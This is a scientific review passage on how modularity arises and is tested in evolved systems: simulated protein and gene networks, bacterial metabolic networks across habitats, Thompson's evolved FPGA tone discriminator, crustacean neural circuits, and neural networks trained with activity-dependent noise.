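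The model represents proteins as chains of 120 positions. A structure specifies which 346 pairs of positions interact, in addition to immediate neighbours, and each possible interaction has a random value that depends on the amino acids at the two positions. The lower the sum of a sequence's interaction values, the fitter it is. Every so often the environment changes, which replaces some of the values with new random ones. Between changes, sequences mutate and exchange segments of ten positions, and the fitter half survives.

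Sun and Deem let 300 structures compete, each with 1,000 sequences. At first, about 22 of the 346 interactions in each structure were between positions in the same segment, as expected by chance. This number rose steadily when the environment changed every 20 rounds and each value had a 40 per cent chance of being redrawn. It did not rise if they removed either the environmental changes or the exchange of segments. More severe changes made it rise faster, and so did more frequent ones, up to a point. When the environment changed more often than every five rounds, the sequences could not adapt in time and modularity declined.

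A segment that works well in one sequence will probably work well in another if most of its interactions are internal. If it interacts mostly with positions elsewhere, the exchange puts it alongside positions it did not evolve with. A modular structure lets a good segment spread quickly through the population, but this is useful only if the environment keeps creating a need for new segments.

An obvious objection is that the experimenters chose the modules in advance, because sequences exchange the same segments that are used to measure modularity. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* acknowledges that the model restricts transfer to blocks of equal length. Sun and Deem defend this choice by pointing out that long noncoding stretches separate the coding parts of many genes, so exchanges will usually move whole parts. They also tried exchanges with random lengths and starting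 positions, and the number of interactions within the original segments still rose.

The second test does not show that separate modules formed, because its result could also come from a preference for interactions between nearby positions. Suppose the 346 interactions link positions between two and nine places apart and are spread evenly along the chain. This structure would have no boundaries between modules, but about 163 of its interactions would fall within the 12 segments, over seven times as many as in a random structure.

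The competition between structures also differs from ordinary natural selection. The simulation ranks each structure by the average fitness of its sequences over about 10,000 changes of environment, and keeps the best 5 per cent. This comes close to selecting for evolvability directly. In a real population, a mutation that makes a protein more modular would have to survive for many generations before its average advantage became apparent.

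### Causes that act together

Clune and colleagues found the highest modularity when they combined a connection cost with alternating goals. They suggest that a cost could produce the first modules, even while the goal stays the same. Until then, selection for quick adaptation can't favour modules, because no network is modular enough to adapt faster than the others. Friedlander and colleagues expect multiplicative mutations to help in a similar way, by making modules evolve under a wider range of changing goals, but they did not test this.

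Espinosa-Soto tested whether sparseness helps modularity evolve when a network must produce two patterns of activity. He scored each network's modularity relative to random networks with the same number of connections, in standard deviations. In networks with about 30 of the 100 possible connections, adding the second pattern raised the average score from −0.14 to 2.57. With about 70 connections, it rose from 0.07 to 1.29. Dense networks can therefore become modular, but less so than sparse ones, and fewer populations of dense networks evolved to produce both patterns. When networks had to produce only one pattern, making them sparser did not raise the score.

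He concluded that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, but that it strengthens the effect of selection for several patterns of gene activity. This is compatible with the retina results, because the retina task has two subtasks that a connection cost can separate, whereas selection for a single pattern of gene activity favors no particular division of the genes.

Noise in the starting states had a similar effect to sparseness. When the chance that a gene started in the wrong state rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the average score rose from 2.01 to 2.64. A connection between groups may do harm only when the genes start in certain states, so more varied starting states expose more of these connections to selection.

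Espinosa-Soto also examined 12 published models of real gene networks that control development in plants and animals. All 12 were more modular than random networks with the same number of connections at each gene, with scores from 0.4 to 11.3. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, all 12 would be positive by chance about once in 4,000 times, so sparseness alone is a poor explanation. Each of the 12 networks produces several patterns of gene activity, as his account requires. But the sample has no networks that produce only one pattern, so we can't tell from it whether the number of patterns made the difference.

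## Comparisons across living species

If modules arise because goals keep changing, species from variable habitats should have more modular networks than species from constant ones. Kashtan and Alon's 2005 paper on logic circuits also reported normalised Q, a measure of modularity, for three real networks: 0.54 for the genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.54 for the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and 0.58 for signalling molecules in human cells. The logic circuits became about as modular as these networks under alternating goals.

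This agreement doesn't show what made the real networks modular. All three come from organisms whose surroundings change, so there is no network from a constant habitat to compare them with. A connection cost could also have produced similar values. A better test is to compare the same kind of network in many species with different habitats.

### Metabolic networks of 117 bacteria

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, ran such a test on metabolism, the chemical reactions that turn nutrients into energy and cell material. A genome shows which enzymes a bacterium can make, and the KEGG database lists the reactions that each enzyme speeds up. For each of 117 species, they drew a network whose nodes are metabolites, the chemicals that take part in these reactions, and linked two metabolites if a reaction converts one into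 the other. They left out very common chemicals such as ATP and water, which would have linked almost every metabolite to every other, and kept only the largest connected part of each network.

They then ranked six classes of habitat from the most constant to the most variable.

| Class | Habitat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Only in or on a host | 35 |
| Specialised | An unusual setting, such as a deep-sea vent | 5 |
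| Aquatic | Fresh water or sea, without a host | 4 |
| Facultative | Free-living, but often with a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several very different habitats | 28 |
| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

The ranking relies on judgement, but the share of genes coding for regulatory proteins tended to rise in the same order. This makes sense if bacteria in variable habitats have more need to switch genes on and off.

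Networks were least modular in obligate bacteria, more modular in specialised and aquatic bacteria, and most modular in the facultative, multiple and terrestrial classes. The correlation between modularity and habitat rank was 0.63. Only 12 species belong to the specialised, aquatic and terrestrial classes, so the result mostly reflects the difference between the obligate bacteria and the 70 species in the facultative and multiple classes.

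Obligate bacteria also have small networks. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 metabolites, but it fell to 0.24 when they controlled statistically for size. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in modularity, while one of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation that size does not explain.

Two closely related bacteria illustrate how a constant habitat might merge modules. *E. coli* moves between the gut and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. *E. coli* has two separate routes from the chemical PRPP to the chemical AICAR. One is part of the pathway that makes purines, which are components of DNA, and the other is part of the pathway for the amino acid histidine. If its surroundings contain histidine, *E. coli* can turn down the histidine pathway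 and still make purines. *Buchnera* makes histidine for its host all the time, so it can use the AICAR from that pathway to make purines. The two pathways have partly merged, and many of the genes now serve both.

The merged design has fewer enzymes and is harder to divide into separate parts, like the circuits that evolved under a fixed goal. But this comparison covers only one pair of pathways, and symbionts also lose genes for other reasons.

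*The evolution of modularity in bacterial metabolic networks* (Kreimer, Borenstein and colleagues, 2008) extended the comparison to more than 300 bacteria. The nodes in these networks were enzymes, and two enzymes were linked if one's product was the other's raw material. Modularity varied with network size, habitat, and horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between bacteria that are not parent and offspring. Pathogens that alternate between hosts had more modular networks than pathogens with a single host. This contrast corresponds more closely to the theory than the six broad classes do, because alternating between hosts repeatedly changes a pathogen's goal.

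### The effect disappears with a newer database

In *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, Takemoto (2013) repeated the analysis on 115 of the 117 species, using an older and a newer database of metabolic reactions. One of the two species left out turned out not to be a bacterium. The table gives rank correlations with normalised Q.

| | Older database | Newer database |
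|---|---|---|
| Habitat variability | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Gene transfer, metabolite networks | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Gene transfer, enzyme networks | 0.37 | 0.12 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. Gene transfer is also a confound, since bacteria from variable habitats had acquired more genes by transfer (a correlation of 0.29). If exchanging genes favours modules, as in Sun and Deem's simulations, modularity could correlate with habitat variability even if changing goals had no effect. But the measure of transfer covers only recent events, so the newer data don't rule out an effect of older transfers.

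The database update added 59 per cent more metabolites and 69 per cent more links to the average network. In bacteria from variable habitats, a larger share of the new links joined existing metabolites, and such links can blur the boundaries between modules. For example, adding a second link between two triangles joined by one link lowers the modularity score, Q, from 0.36 to 0.25. In obligate bacteria, more of the new links came with new metabolites, as parts of pathways missing from the older database, and these can form modules of their own. Takemoto calls this explanation speculative, but networks with a larger share of links between old metabolites did tend to lose more modularity.

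The older database gave a correlation of 0.31, about half of what Parter and colleagues had found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but how the networks were drawn may also have mattered. Takemoto linked two metabolites only if carbon atoms pass from one to the other, which is stricter than the original rule. The newer database is still incomplete, so a later update could change the result again.

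### Small genomes and small networks

Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, examined 1,021 species. They could not reproduce the habitat trend in networks whose nodes were metabolites, but they found a clear trend in networks whose nodes were enzymes, both in 116 bacteria and in a larger set of 806 microbes. Takemoto cites them only for the metabolite result.

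But the number of enzymes rose across the habitat classes just as modularity did. Across species, the number of enzymes had a correlation of 0.85 with normalised Q, although normalisation is supposed to remove the effect of network size. Zhou and Nakhleh suggest that this may be because metabolic networks resemble chains, and longer chains have a higher Q. The best division of a ten-node chain has a Q of 0.44 and that of a 100-node chain has a Q of 0.81, though neither chain has natural boundaries.

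Symbionts have few enzymes because their genomes have shrunk. A host supplies many of the substances that a free-living bacterium has to make, so selection no longer preserves the genes for making them. Many symbionts also live in small, isolated populations, where genetic drift can spread somewhat harmful gene losses. In the group of bacteria that includes both *E. coli* and *Buchnera*, the insect symbionts had at most 366 enzymes, while the other species had at least 459.

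Zhou and Nakhleh separated the effect of habitat from that of size by comparing only species with similar numbers of enzymes. Habitat made a significant difference in four of the 16 groups with enough species to test. They conclude that most of the apparent effect of habitat may disappear once size is held constant. However, chance would produce only about one significant result in 16, so some effect may remain. The extra results could also arise because some species within the groups are related.

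Controlling for size could also hide a real effect. Suppose a variable habitat preserves pathways that a symbiont would lose, and these pathways form modules. Habitat would then affect modularity by changing the number of enzymes in the network, and comparing networks of equal size would remove the effect we want to detect. We can't tell from the data whether size is an alternative explanation for the differences in modularity or a step by which habitat produces them.

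In the enzyme networks, bacteria that can live with or without oxygen had more modular networks than those that need it. Size doesn't explain this, since the numbers of enzymes didn't differ significantly. Takemoto found a small difference in the same direction in metabolite networks. But the two studies had opposite results for bacteria that live only without oxygen. Compared with those of oxygen-dependent bacteria, their enzyme networks were less modular and their metabolite networks were more modular.

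### Archaea, flies and mammals

Species are not independent observations. Twenty symbionts descended from one ancestral symbiont may all have inherited the same small network, so they provide little more evidence than one would. Parter and colleagues found that close relatives were hardly more similar in modularity than distant ones, with a correlation of only 0.1 between difference in modularity and distance on the family tree. This somewhat reduces the concern, but they did not recalculate the habitat trend with a correction for ancestry.

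Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no effect of habitat on modularity among 45 species. The test was weak because 41 of the species were specialised or aquatic and only four lived in multiple habitats, and Takemoto and Borjigin say their finding doesn't contradict the bacterial result. Modularity was lower in species that grow best at higher temperatures, perhaps because fewer enzymes remain stable in the heat and alternative pathways disappear.

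Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, studied 11 fruit fly and 14 mammal species, measuring habitat variability by the range of climates in which each species lives. To correct for shared ancestry, he analysed differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree instead of the species themselves. In metabolite networks, modularity did not correlate positively with habitat variability, with or without this correction. In the enzyme networks of mammals, a weak positive correlation disappeared after the correction.

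The enzyme networks of flies were an exception. One version of Q still had a rank correlation of 0.78 with habitat variability after the correction. But fly species that live in more climates also have more duplicated genes, and duplication accounted for modularity better than habitat did. Two copies of an enzyme often share neighbours in the network, so duplication can make a cluster denser without any change of goal. Mammals showed no significant link between duplication and modularity.

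These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. A correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant with 11 species, and about 0.53 with 14. Neither test would be likely to detect a correlation of 0.24, the value left in the original bacterial data after Parter and colleagues controlled for size. It is also doubtful that a fly species living in several climates has faced the repeated changes of metabolic goal that the theory requires.

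### What a correlation could show

Even a strong correlation that remained after all these corrections would not show the direction of causation. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that species with modular networks may adapt more easily and therefore spread into more habitats.

A variable habitat could also favour modules in a different way from the 2005 simulations. Bacteria can adjust to many changes without mutating, so one genome has to work in every condition they meet. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (2011) tested whether this requirement is enough to favour modules. The researchers sampled networks of 831 reactions, the number in a standard model of *E. coli*, and required them to sustain life on up to 89 different sets of nutrients. They defined a module as any set of reactions whose rates always stay in proportion, like the steps of an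 unbranched chain.

Networks that had to work on more sets of nutrients had more modules, even though network size was fixed and nothing changed over time. The extra modules were close to the nutrients, where each new food needs its own route into the cell. The *E. coli* network was more modular than even the most versatile sampled networks, so versatility may be only part of the explanation.

Some modularity may arise without selection. In *Metabolic network modularity arising from simple growth processes* (2012), a model in which networks simply grow, with no changes of habitat, reproduced the modularity of 113 organisms. Takemoto considers such neutral growth the most plausible explanation. The model shows that modules of this kind can form without changing habitats, but habitat could still add to them. Takemoto also cites Holme, Huss and Lee, who found that metabolic networks were modular,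 but not significantly so against a baseline of chemical reactions in atmospheres.

Metabolic networks may be a poor test of the theory because the simulations depended on quick rewiring. Links in metabolic networks change roughly 120 to 3,100 times more slowly than links between genes and their regulators, according to estimates that Takemoto cites. Regulatory networks would be a fairer test, but there is little evidence on them. Singh and colleagues compared three regulatory networks in bacteria and found that the one that steers a cell towards food was more modular than the one that controls spore formation, while the one for taking up DNA had no significant modularity. This is the expected order if direct contact with the environment matters, but three networks can differ in many other ways.

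Goodman and Feldman (2016), in *Stochastically varying environments promote evolution of modularity and hierarchy*, found that randomly changing environments made simulated bacterial metabolic networks more modular. This makes the theory more plausible for metabolism but doesn't settle what happened in real bacteria. In 2019 the University of Illinois reported that Mughal and Caetano-Anollés had reconstructed early metabolism from the ages of enzymes and found it more random and less modular than metabolism today. Kreimer and colleagues had inferred that modularity declined as bacteria specialised. Both could be right if metabolism became modular early and some lineages later lost some of that modularity.

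### Whether the modules match functions

Parter and colleagues also tested whether each network's modules correspond to metabolic functions. They counted a match if a module contained significantly more metabolites from one broad category, such as amino acid synthesis, than expected by chance. Most modules in bacteria from variable habitats matched a function, while those in bacteria from constant habitats usually mixed several.

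Zhou and Nakhleh applied a stricter test to *E. coli* by comparing its modules with established biochemical pathways. No module corresponded to a single pathway. A few pathways lay 50 to 80 per cent inside one module, but most were split among several. The enzymes in a module had more similar functions than enzymes chosen at random, so the modules partly reflect function. But pathways are often thin chains of reactions, and Q is higher for dense clusters, so explaining *E. coli* one module at a time would split many of the pathways that textbooks treat as units.

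## Single evolved circuits that resist decomposition

Comparisons across species reduce each network to a score and reveal little about how any one network works. A few researchers have instead studied single circuits by switching off components or measuring the signals inside. The best-known of these circuits evolved on a computer chip in the 1990s, and the researchers who studied it could explain most but not all of how it worked.

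### A tone discriminator without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array. This chip has a grid of cells and a memory that sets what each cell does and how the cells connect, so changing the memory's contents produces a different circuit. He restricted the evolved circuit to a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, compute a simple logical function of them and pass signals on.

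The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with components outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

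The algorithm kept a population of 50 designs, each a string of 1,800 bits, and tested them on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. Each test played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. Earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. Thompson stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements. With the new score, the best design's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope after about 4,100 generations. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

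The final circuit has many feedback loops and no obvious modules in its wiring. Thompson was not surprised, because nothing in the set-up favoured modules. The goal also stayed fixed, and Kashtan and Alon later found that fixed goals usually produce non-modular circuits.

### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first discarded those with no wired path to the output, which left about half. Separately, a program picked cells at random and clamped them, holding each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. It kept each clamp that did no harm and removed the others. This form of ablation showed that the circuit needed 32 of the 100 cells.

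Thompson had discarded some of these 32 cells in the first step. One of them computed a value that none of its neighbours used, yet clamping it severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Under a measure of structural modularity, they would count as disconnected from the circuit, although the circuit didn't work properly without them.

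The clamping also showed that ablating cells one at a time can miss small effects. In one corner of the array, clamping any single cell lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but clamping all the cells there together made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a clamp had introduced an occasional error.

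### How far the later analysis got

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later redrew the circuit's working cells as a diagram of logic gates and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. All three contain feedback loops. The loop in C supplies the circuit's output and can hold it steady at 0 or 1.

When the input goes high, A and B freeze within 20 nanoseconds and stay frozen until it falls. Their loops pass through gates such as AND, whose output is 0 whenever one input is 0, and a high input sets off a cascade of such gates that cuts every loop. When the input falls, both parts start up again, and the output settles at the right value within 200 nanoseconds. The only relevant difference between the tones is how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one.

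The circuit therefore has to register the length of each pulse while the circuit appears inactive. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They measured at least one signal from every loop and saw no activity. They also built a detector for pulses too short to see from outside the chip, and it found none. Neither a simulation of the logic nor a copy built from separate small chips distinguished the tones.

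They concluded that the timing depends on some subtle physical property of the original chip. Their best guess was that an unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell understood most of what happens after the pulse. Its length affects how part A begins to oscillate, and B and C turn the first moments of this oscillation into a steady output. They reproduced this step in a simulation. This step depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C, and the puzzling cells with no path to the output all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to clamping the cells, so the cells apparently fine-tune the delays.

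Thompson and Layzell also found the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to the input's frequency at all, an ability that selection later refined. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, but the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details that the diagrams don't show, such as the source of an input that a cell ignored.

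Thompson and Layzell could also judge whether the circuit was likely to keep working without understanding the timer. Some circuits with feedback work for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a short test during evolution would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell judged such a failure very unlikely here because this circuit returns to the same logical state whenever the input is high.

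*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) describes the circuit's structure and dynamics as foreign to conventional design and analysis. But the circuit is less tangled than its reputation suggests. One of its three parts starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse, and the other two convert the oscillation into a stable answer. Decomposition failed mainly at separating the circuit from the silicon. Logic gates are good units for most of the explanation, but the timer depends on something that a gate-level description leaves out.

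### Moving the circuit and changing the temperature

The chip's temperature stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output was still steady for one tone, but for the other it occasionally jumped to the wrong value for a brief time. The temperature changes had shifted the range of frequencies over which the output switches between its two values. The circuit was therefore much less sensitive to temperature than common retellings suggest, which claim that it worked at only one temperature.

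The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model, and even in another corner of the same chip. In the new corner, the best design lost about 7 per cent of its score. But another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. When Thompson moved this population back to the original corner, the best design again did worse, but another one worked perfectly.

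Because evolution adapted so easily, Thompson planned to test each design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes the experiment that followed, in which the original population evolved further on five chips, each kept at some extreme of temperature, power supply or other conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

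A design that works on several chips can't rely on a quirk of one of them, so varying the chips and temperatures should remove some of the dependence on hidden physical details. It gives much less reason to expect modules, because the task was always to tell the same two tones apart, whereas modularly varying goals change the task itself. A circuit that tolerates heat could be just as tangled as one that doesn't, and it could still use a physical effect that all the chips share.

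Thompson's chip soon went out of production, and manufacturers stopped publishing the details needed to evolve circuits on its successors. This largely halted such experiments for about two decades, until programmers worked out the configuration format of a newer chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve an oscillator with a set frequency. When they loaded the result onto three other chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered after cooling.

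They had also loaded a simple oscillator of their own design onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, a difference of about 6 per cent. The chips therefore differed only slightly, but the evolved circuit depended on those differences far more than the designed one did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the evolved oscillator was unstable even on its own chip, where its frequency could be up to 100 Hz off target.

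*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, also reports evolved oscillators whose frequency depended on the temperature and on the particular chip. Dependence on the chip has therefore been found more than once, but the detailed account of how such a circuit works comes from one circuit.

### Modules that exist only some of the time

Parts that fail to separate in a wiring diagram may still separate when the system is running. Suppose a system has parts numbered 1 to 10. In one condition, parts 1 to 5 all interact with one another, and so do parts 6 to 10. In another condition, the odd-numbered parts all interact with one another, and so do the even-numbered ones. In either condition, the system consists of two modules with no links between them and has a Q of 0.5. But a diagram of every connection the system ever uses contains 32 of the 45 possible links, and dividing it in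 either way gives a Q of only 0.125.

This system has four modules, which overlap and are temporary, though someone who had only the complete diagram might conclude that it has none. It can still be explained component by component if the explanation specifies the condition. A system with no modules can't be explained this way, because its parts remain entangled in every condition, however the units are chosen.

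The three gap gene subcircuits that Verd and colleagues found in the fruit fly embryo are a real example of overlapping modules. They share a pattern of regulation that combines two familiar designs, a ring of three genes in which each represses the next and a pair of genes that repress each other. In a ring, the genes' activity tends to rise and fall in turn. A pair tends to act as a switch, because whichever gene is more active shuts the other down.

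A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates how one pattern can behave in both ways. Suppose that gene A represses B, B represses C and C represses A, each with a strength of 1, and that B also represses A with a strength of d. Let a, b and c be small departures from a balanced state, each of which would fade at a rate of 1 if left alone:

da/dt = −a − d·b − c

db/dt = −b − a

dc/dt = −c − b.

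A disturbance to the balanced state grows or shrinks as exp((λ − 1)t), where λ satisfies λ³ − dλ + 1 = 0. If d is 1, two of the three values of λ are complex, 0.66 ± 0.56i, so the disturbance oscillates as it dies away. If d is 3, all three values are real and the largest, about 1.53, is greater than 1, so the disturbance grows and the circuit tips to one side or the other like a switch. The balanced state becomes unstable when d passes 2. A small change in one strength changes the kind of behaviour near this point but would make little difference far from it.

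Verd and colleagues found that some of the gap gene subcircuits are close to a critical point of this general kind and others are not. They use this to explain why some features of the pattern have evolved more readily than others. Dividing the network into subcircuits therefore helps explain how it evolves as well as describe it. However, the evidence for the subcircuits comes from a model, so the division is only as reliable as the model's fit to the embryo.

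### One circuit with two functions

*A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues, 2017) reports the search for two-function gene circuits that Verd and colleagues describe. It examines the circuits in which both functions depend on every gene. Deleting genes reveals no modules in these circuits, because losing any gene disrupts both functions.

Some of them can still be taken apart by treating the links between genes as the parts. Jiménez and colleagues call these circuits hybrid. Each consists of two simpler circuits, one for each function, that use the same genes. One can study the links that produce the first function, then those that produce the second, and finally how the two sets combine.

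Other circuits, called emergent, do not contain two simpler circuits of this kind. Their two functions arise from the circuit as a whole, and its behaviour is harder to predict from its parts. The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrid ones, so there is no reason to expect evolution to avoid them for being fragile. But the search shows only which circuits can exist, not which ones evolution would find. The circuits are also small enough that a researcher can simulate one completely and follow every gene. A circuit with hundreds of genes and no subcircuits would be much harder to analyse.

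Other searches suggest that a small circuit's wiring reveals little about its function. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* examines 104 ways to wire three genes together and 64 possible single functions. Every function was possible with at least 60 per cent of the wirings, and eight functions were possible with all of them. The strengths of the links and the way each gene combines its inputs largely determine what the circuit does.

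A circuit's wiring becomes more informative as the circuit takes on more functions, because fewer wirings can perform them all. In *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2013) examined millions of model circuits and found that the number able to perform k functions fell exponentially as k rose. Many circuits could still perform a modest number of functions, so evolution would have had many alternatives, including tangled ones.

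### Neurons that change circuits

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls much of the stomach's movement. It produces a fast rhythm, with a cycle of about a second, that filters food, and a slower one that drives the teeth inside the stomach. Biologists can record from these neurons with electrodes and identify the same ones in one animal after another, and they have mapped most of the connections between them.

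The map does not divide neatly into one circuit for each rhythm. In crabs, many of the neurons can fire in time with the fast rhythm, the slow rhythm or both. Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins showed in 1989 how a neuron in the spiny lobster switches circuits. Stimulating a sensory nerve suppressed the neuron's ability to sustain bursts of activity. The neuron then left the fast rhythm and joined a different one, which controls another region of the stomach. The stimulus changed the cell's properties and left its connections in place.

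In 1991, Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins described a more drastic change in the European lobster. When a pair of neurons becomes active, it breaks up several circuits and combines some of their neurons into a new one, which produces a rhythm for swallowing. Ablating one of the recombined neurons would therefore show a different function depending on what the lobster was doing at the time.

These circuits are modules in the functional sense while they last. Physiologists can explain each rhythm by the neurons that produce it, but they also have to explain what assembles the circuits and takes them apart. A single diagram with permanent boundaries would misdescribe a neuron that works in two circuits, whichever one it was assigned to.

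### Which circuits get dissected

A circuit that separates neatly into the expected parts makes a dull paper, so the published cases probably exaggerate how tangled evolved circuits are. Thompson and Layzell introduced the tone discriminator as probably the strangest evolved circuit anyone had reported. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) selected the 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from 90 submissions by researchers who work with simulated evolution, and they call the result a "greatest hits" collection. They also point out that most such surprises are never published, because researchers treat them as bugs to fix. Anecdotes selected this way can't be used to estimate how often evolution produces something strange.

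Reports can also easily leave out failed attempts. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, that evolved in liquid crystal instead of on a conventional chip. It mentions that some attempts failed and shows the response of one that succeeded. Even with complete reporting, one dissected circuit would show only that evolution can produce such a design.

Thompson's set-up also made a strange result more likely. Thompson wanted evolution to exploit the physics of the chip, so he left out the restrictions that engineers use to keep circuits understandable, such as a clock and limits on feedback. Other researchers kept some of those restrictions. Gordon and Bentley describe a group in Japan that prohibited feedback so that evolved circuits would work the same way on any chip as they did in simulation. Restrictions like this make it much harder for a circuit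 to rely on hidden physical effects, but its logic can still be tangled, as it was in Kashtan and Alon's simulated circuits.

Biologists' preference for studying modular systems also creates a bias in the opposite direction, and Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this preference may hinder understanding of real circuits. A circuit that nobody can decompose is unlikely to become a textbook example, and a researcher who makes no progress with it may publish nothing. The stomach ganglion and the gap genes became standard subjects partly because they have few components and are unusually easy to study.

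## Training experiments with small neural networks

When a network learns two unrelated tasks by ordinary gradient descent, its hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the outputs) usually contribute to both. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, already described this as well known.

Bullinaria tested whether evolution would give each task its own neurons if training didn't. Each network saw one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a grid and had to report both the shape and the position. The networks learned by gradient descent during their lives, while an evolutionary algorithm chose how many of their 18 hidden neurons served only the shape, only the position, or both. When training reduced the squared error, separate groups of neurons evolved for the two tasks. When it reduced the cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, every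 neuron came to serve both tasks, and these networks learned better. With 36 hidden neurons and squared error, separate groups evolved in only some runs. So whether separation helped depended on details of the training method as well as on the tasks.

More recent experiments have looked for conditions under which gradient descent finds separate groups by itself.

### Noise that grows with activity

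Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used a task that divides perfectly into four separate parts. The network receives four random numbers and must compute a different curved function of each. It has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The modular solution has a separate channel for each number, but far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them in the later ones.

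With ordinary training, the network learned a mixed solution. Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the activity h of each hidden neuron during training, with a variance of σ²|h|^α. If α is 0, every neuron gets the same amount of noise. If α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the activity, as it does in some biological neurons. If α is 2, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the activity. The network stayed mixed when α was 0 but formed four groups of neurons, one for each function, when α was 1 or 2.

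To see why constant noise has no such effect, suppose that an output is a weighted sum of hidden activities, Σwₖhₖ. Noise ηₖ on each neuron changes the output by Σwₖηₖ. The noise averages zero and is independent from neuron to neuron, so the expected squared error rises by

Σ wₖ² × (variance of ηₖ) = σ² Σ wₖ²|hₖ|^α.

When α is 0, this is σ²Σwₖ², the usual penalty on squared weights. As the earlier two-layer example showed, that penalty is the same whether two neurons carry the signals s and t separately or carry the mixtures (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2, which the next layer unmixes.

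Noise that grows with activity doesn't always favour separation either. In the same example, when α is 2, the added error is σ²(s² + t²) whether the signals are separated or mixed, because the squares of the two mixtures also add up to s² + t². Separating the signals should therefore give a purely linear network no advantage, and Qian and colleagues' linear network stayed mixed.

When α is 1, the added error is proportional to |s| + |t| for the separate neurons and to √2 times the larger of |s| and |t| for the mixed ones. If only one signal is active, with a size of 1, the relative added error is 1 for separate neurons and 1.41 for mixed ones. If both signals have a size of 1, it is 2 for separate neurons and still 1.41 for mixed ones. Separate neurons therefore add less error if the signals seldom occur together. Consistent with this, a linear network formed separate groups when α was 1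 and each training example had only one non-zero input.

Qian and colleagues give a less exact account of non-linear networks. In a mixed network, the effects of the three irrelevant inputs on each output have to cancel out, and noise disturbs the cancellation. Separation was clearest when the neurons' activity kept rising with their input, and weaker when the activity levelled off.

They then removed the noise and penalised the corresponding quantity directly, adding up w²|h|^α over all the connections, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activity of the neuron it comes from. A strong connection adds a lot to this penalty if it comes from a busy neuron, but little if it comes from a quiet one. Training with the penalty also produced four groups.

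| Added to the training of the non-linear network | Four separate groups? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Constant noise | No |
| Penalty on squared weights | No |
| Noise that grows with activity (α = 1 or 2) | Yes |
| Penalty on squared weights times activity (α = 1 or 2) | Yes |
| Dropout | Yes |

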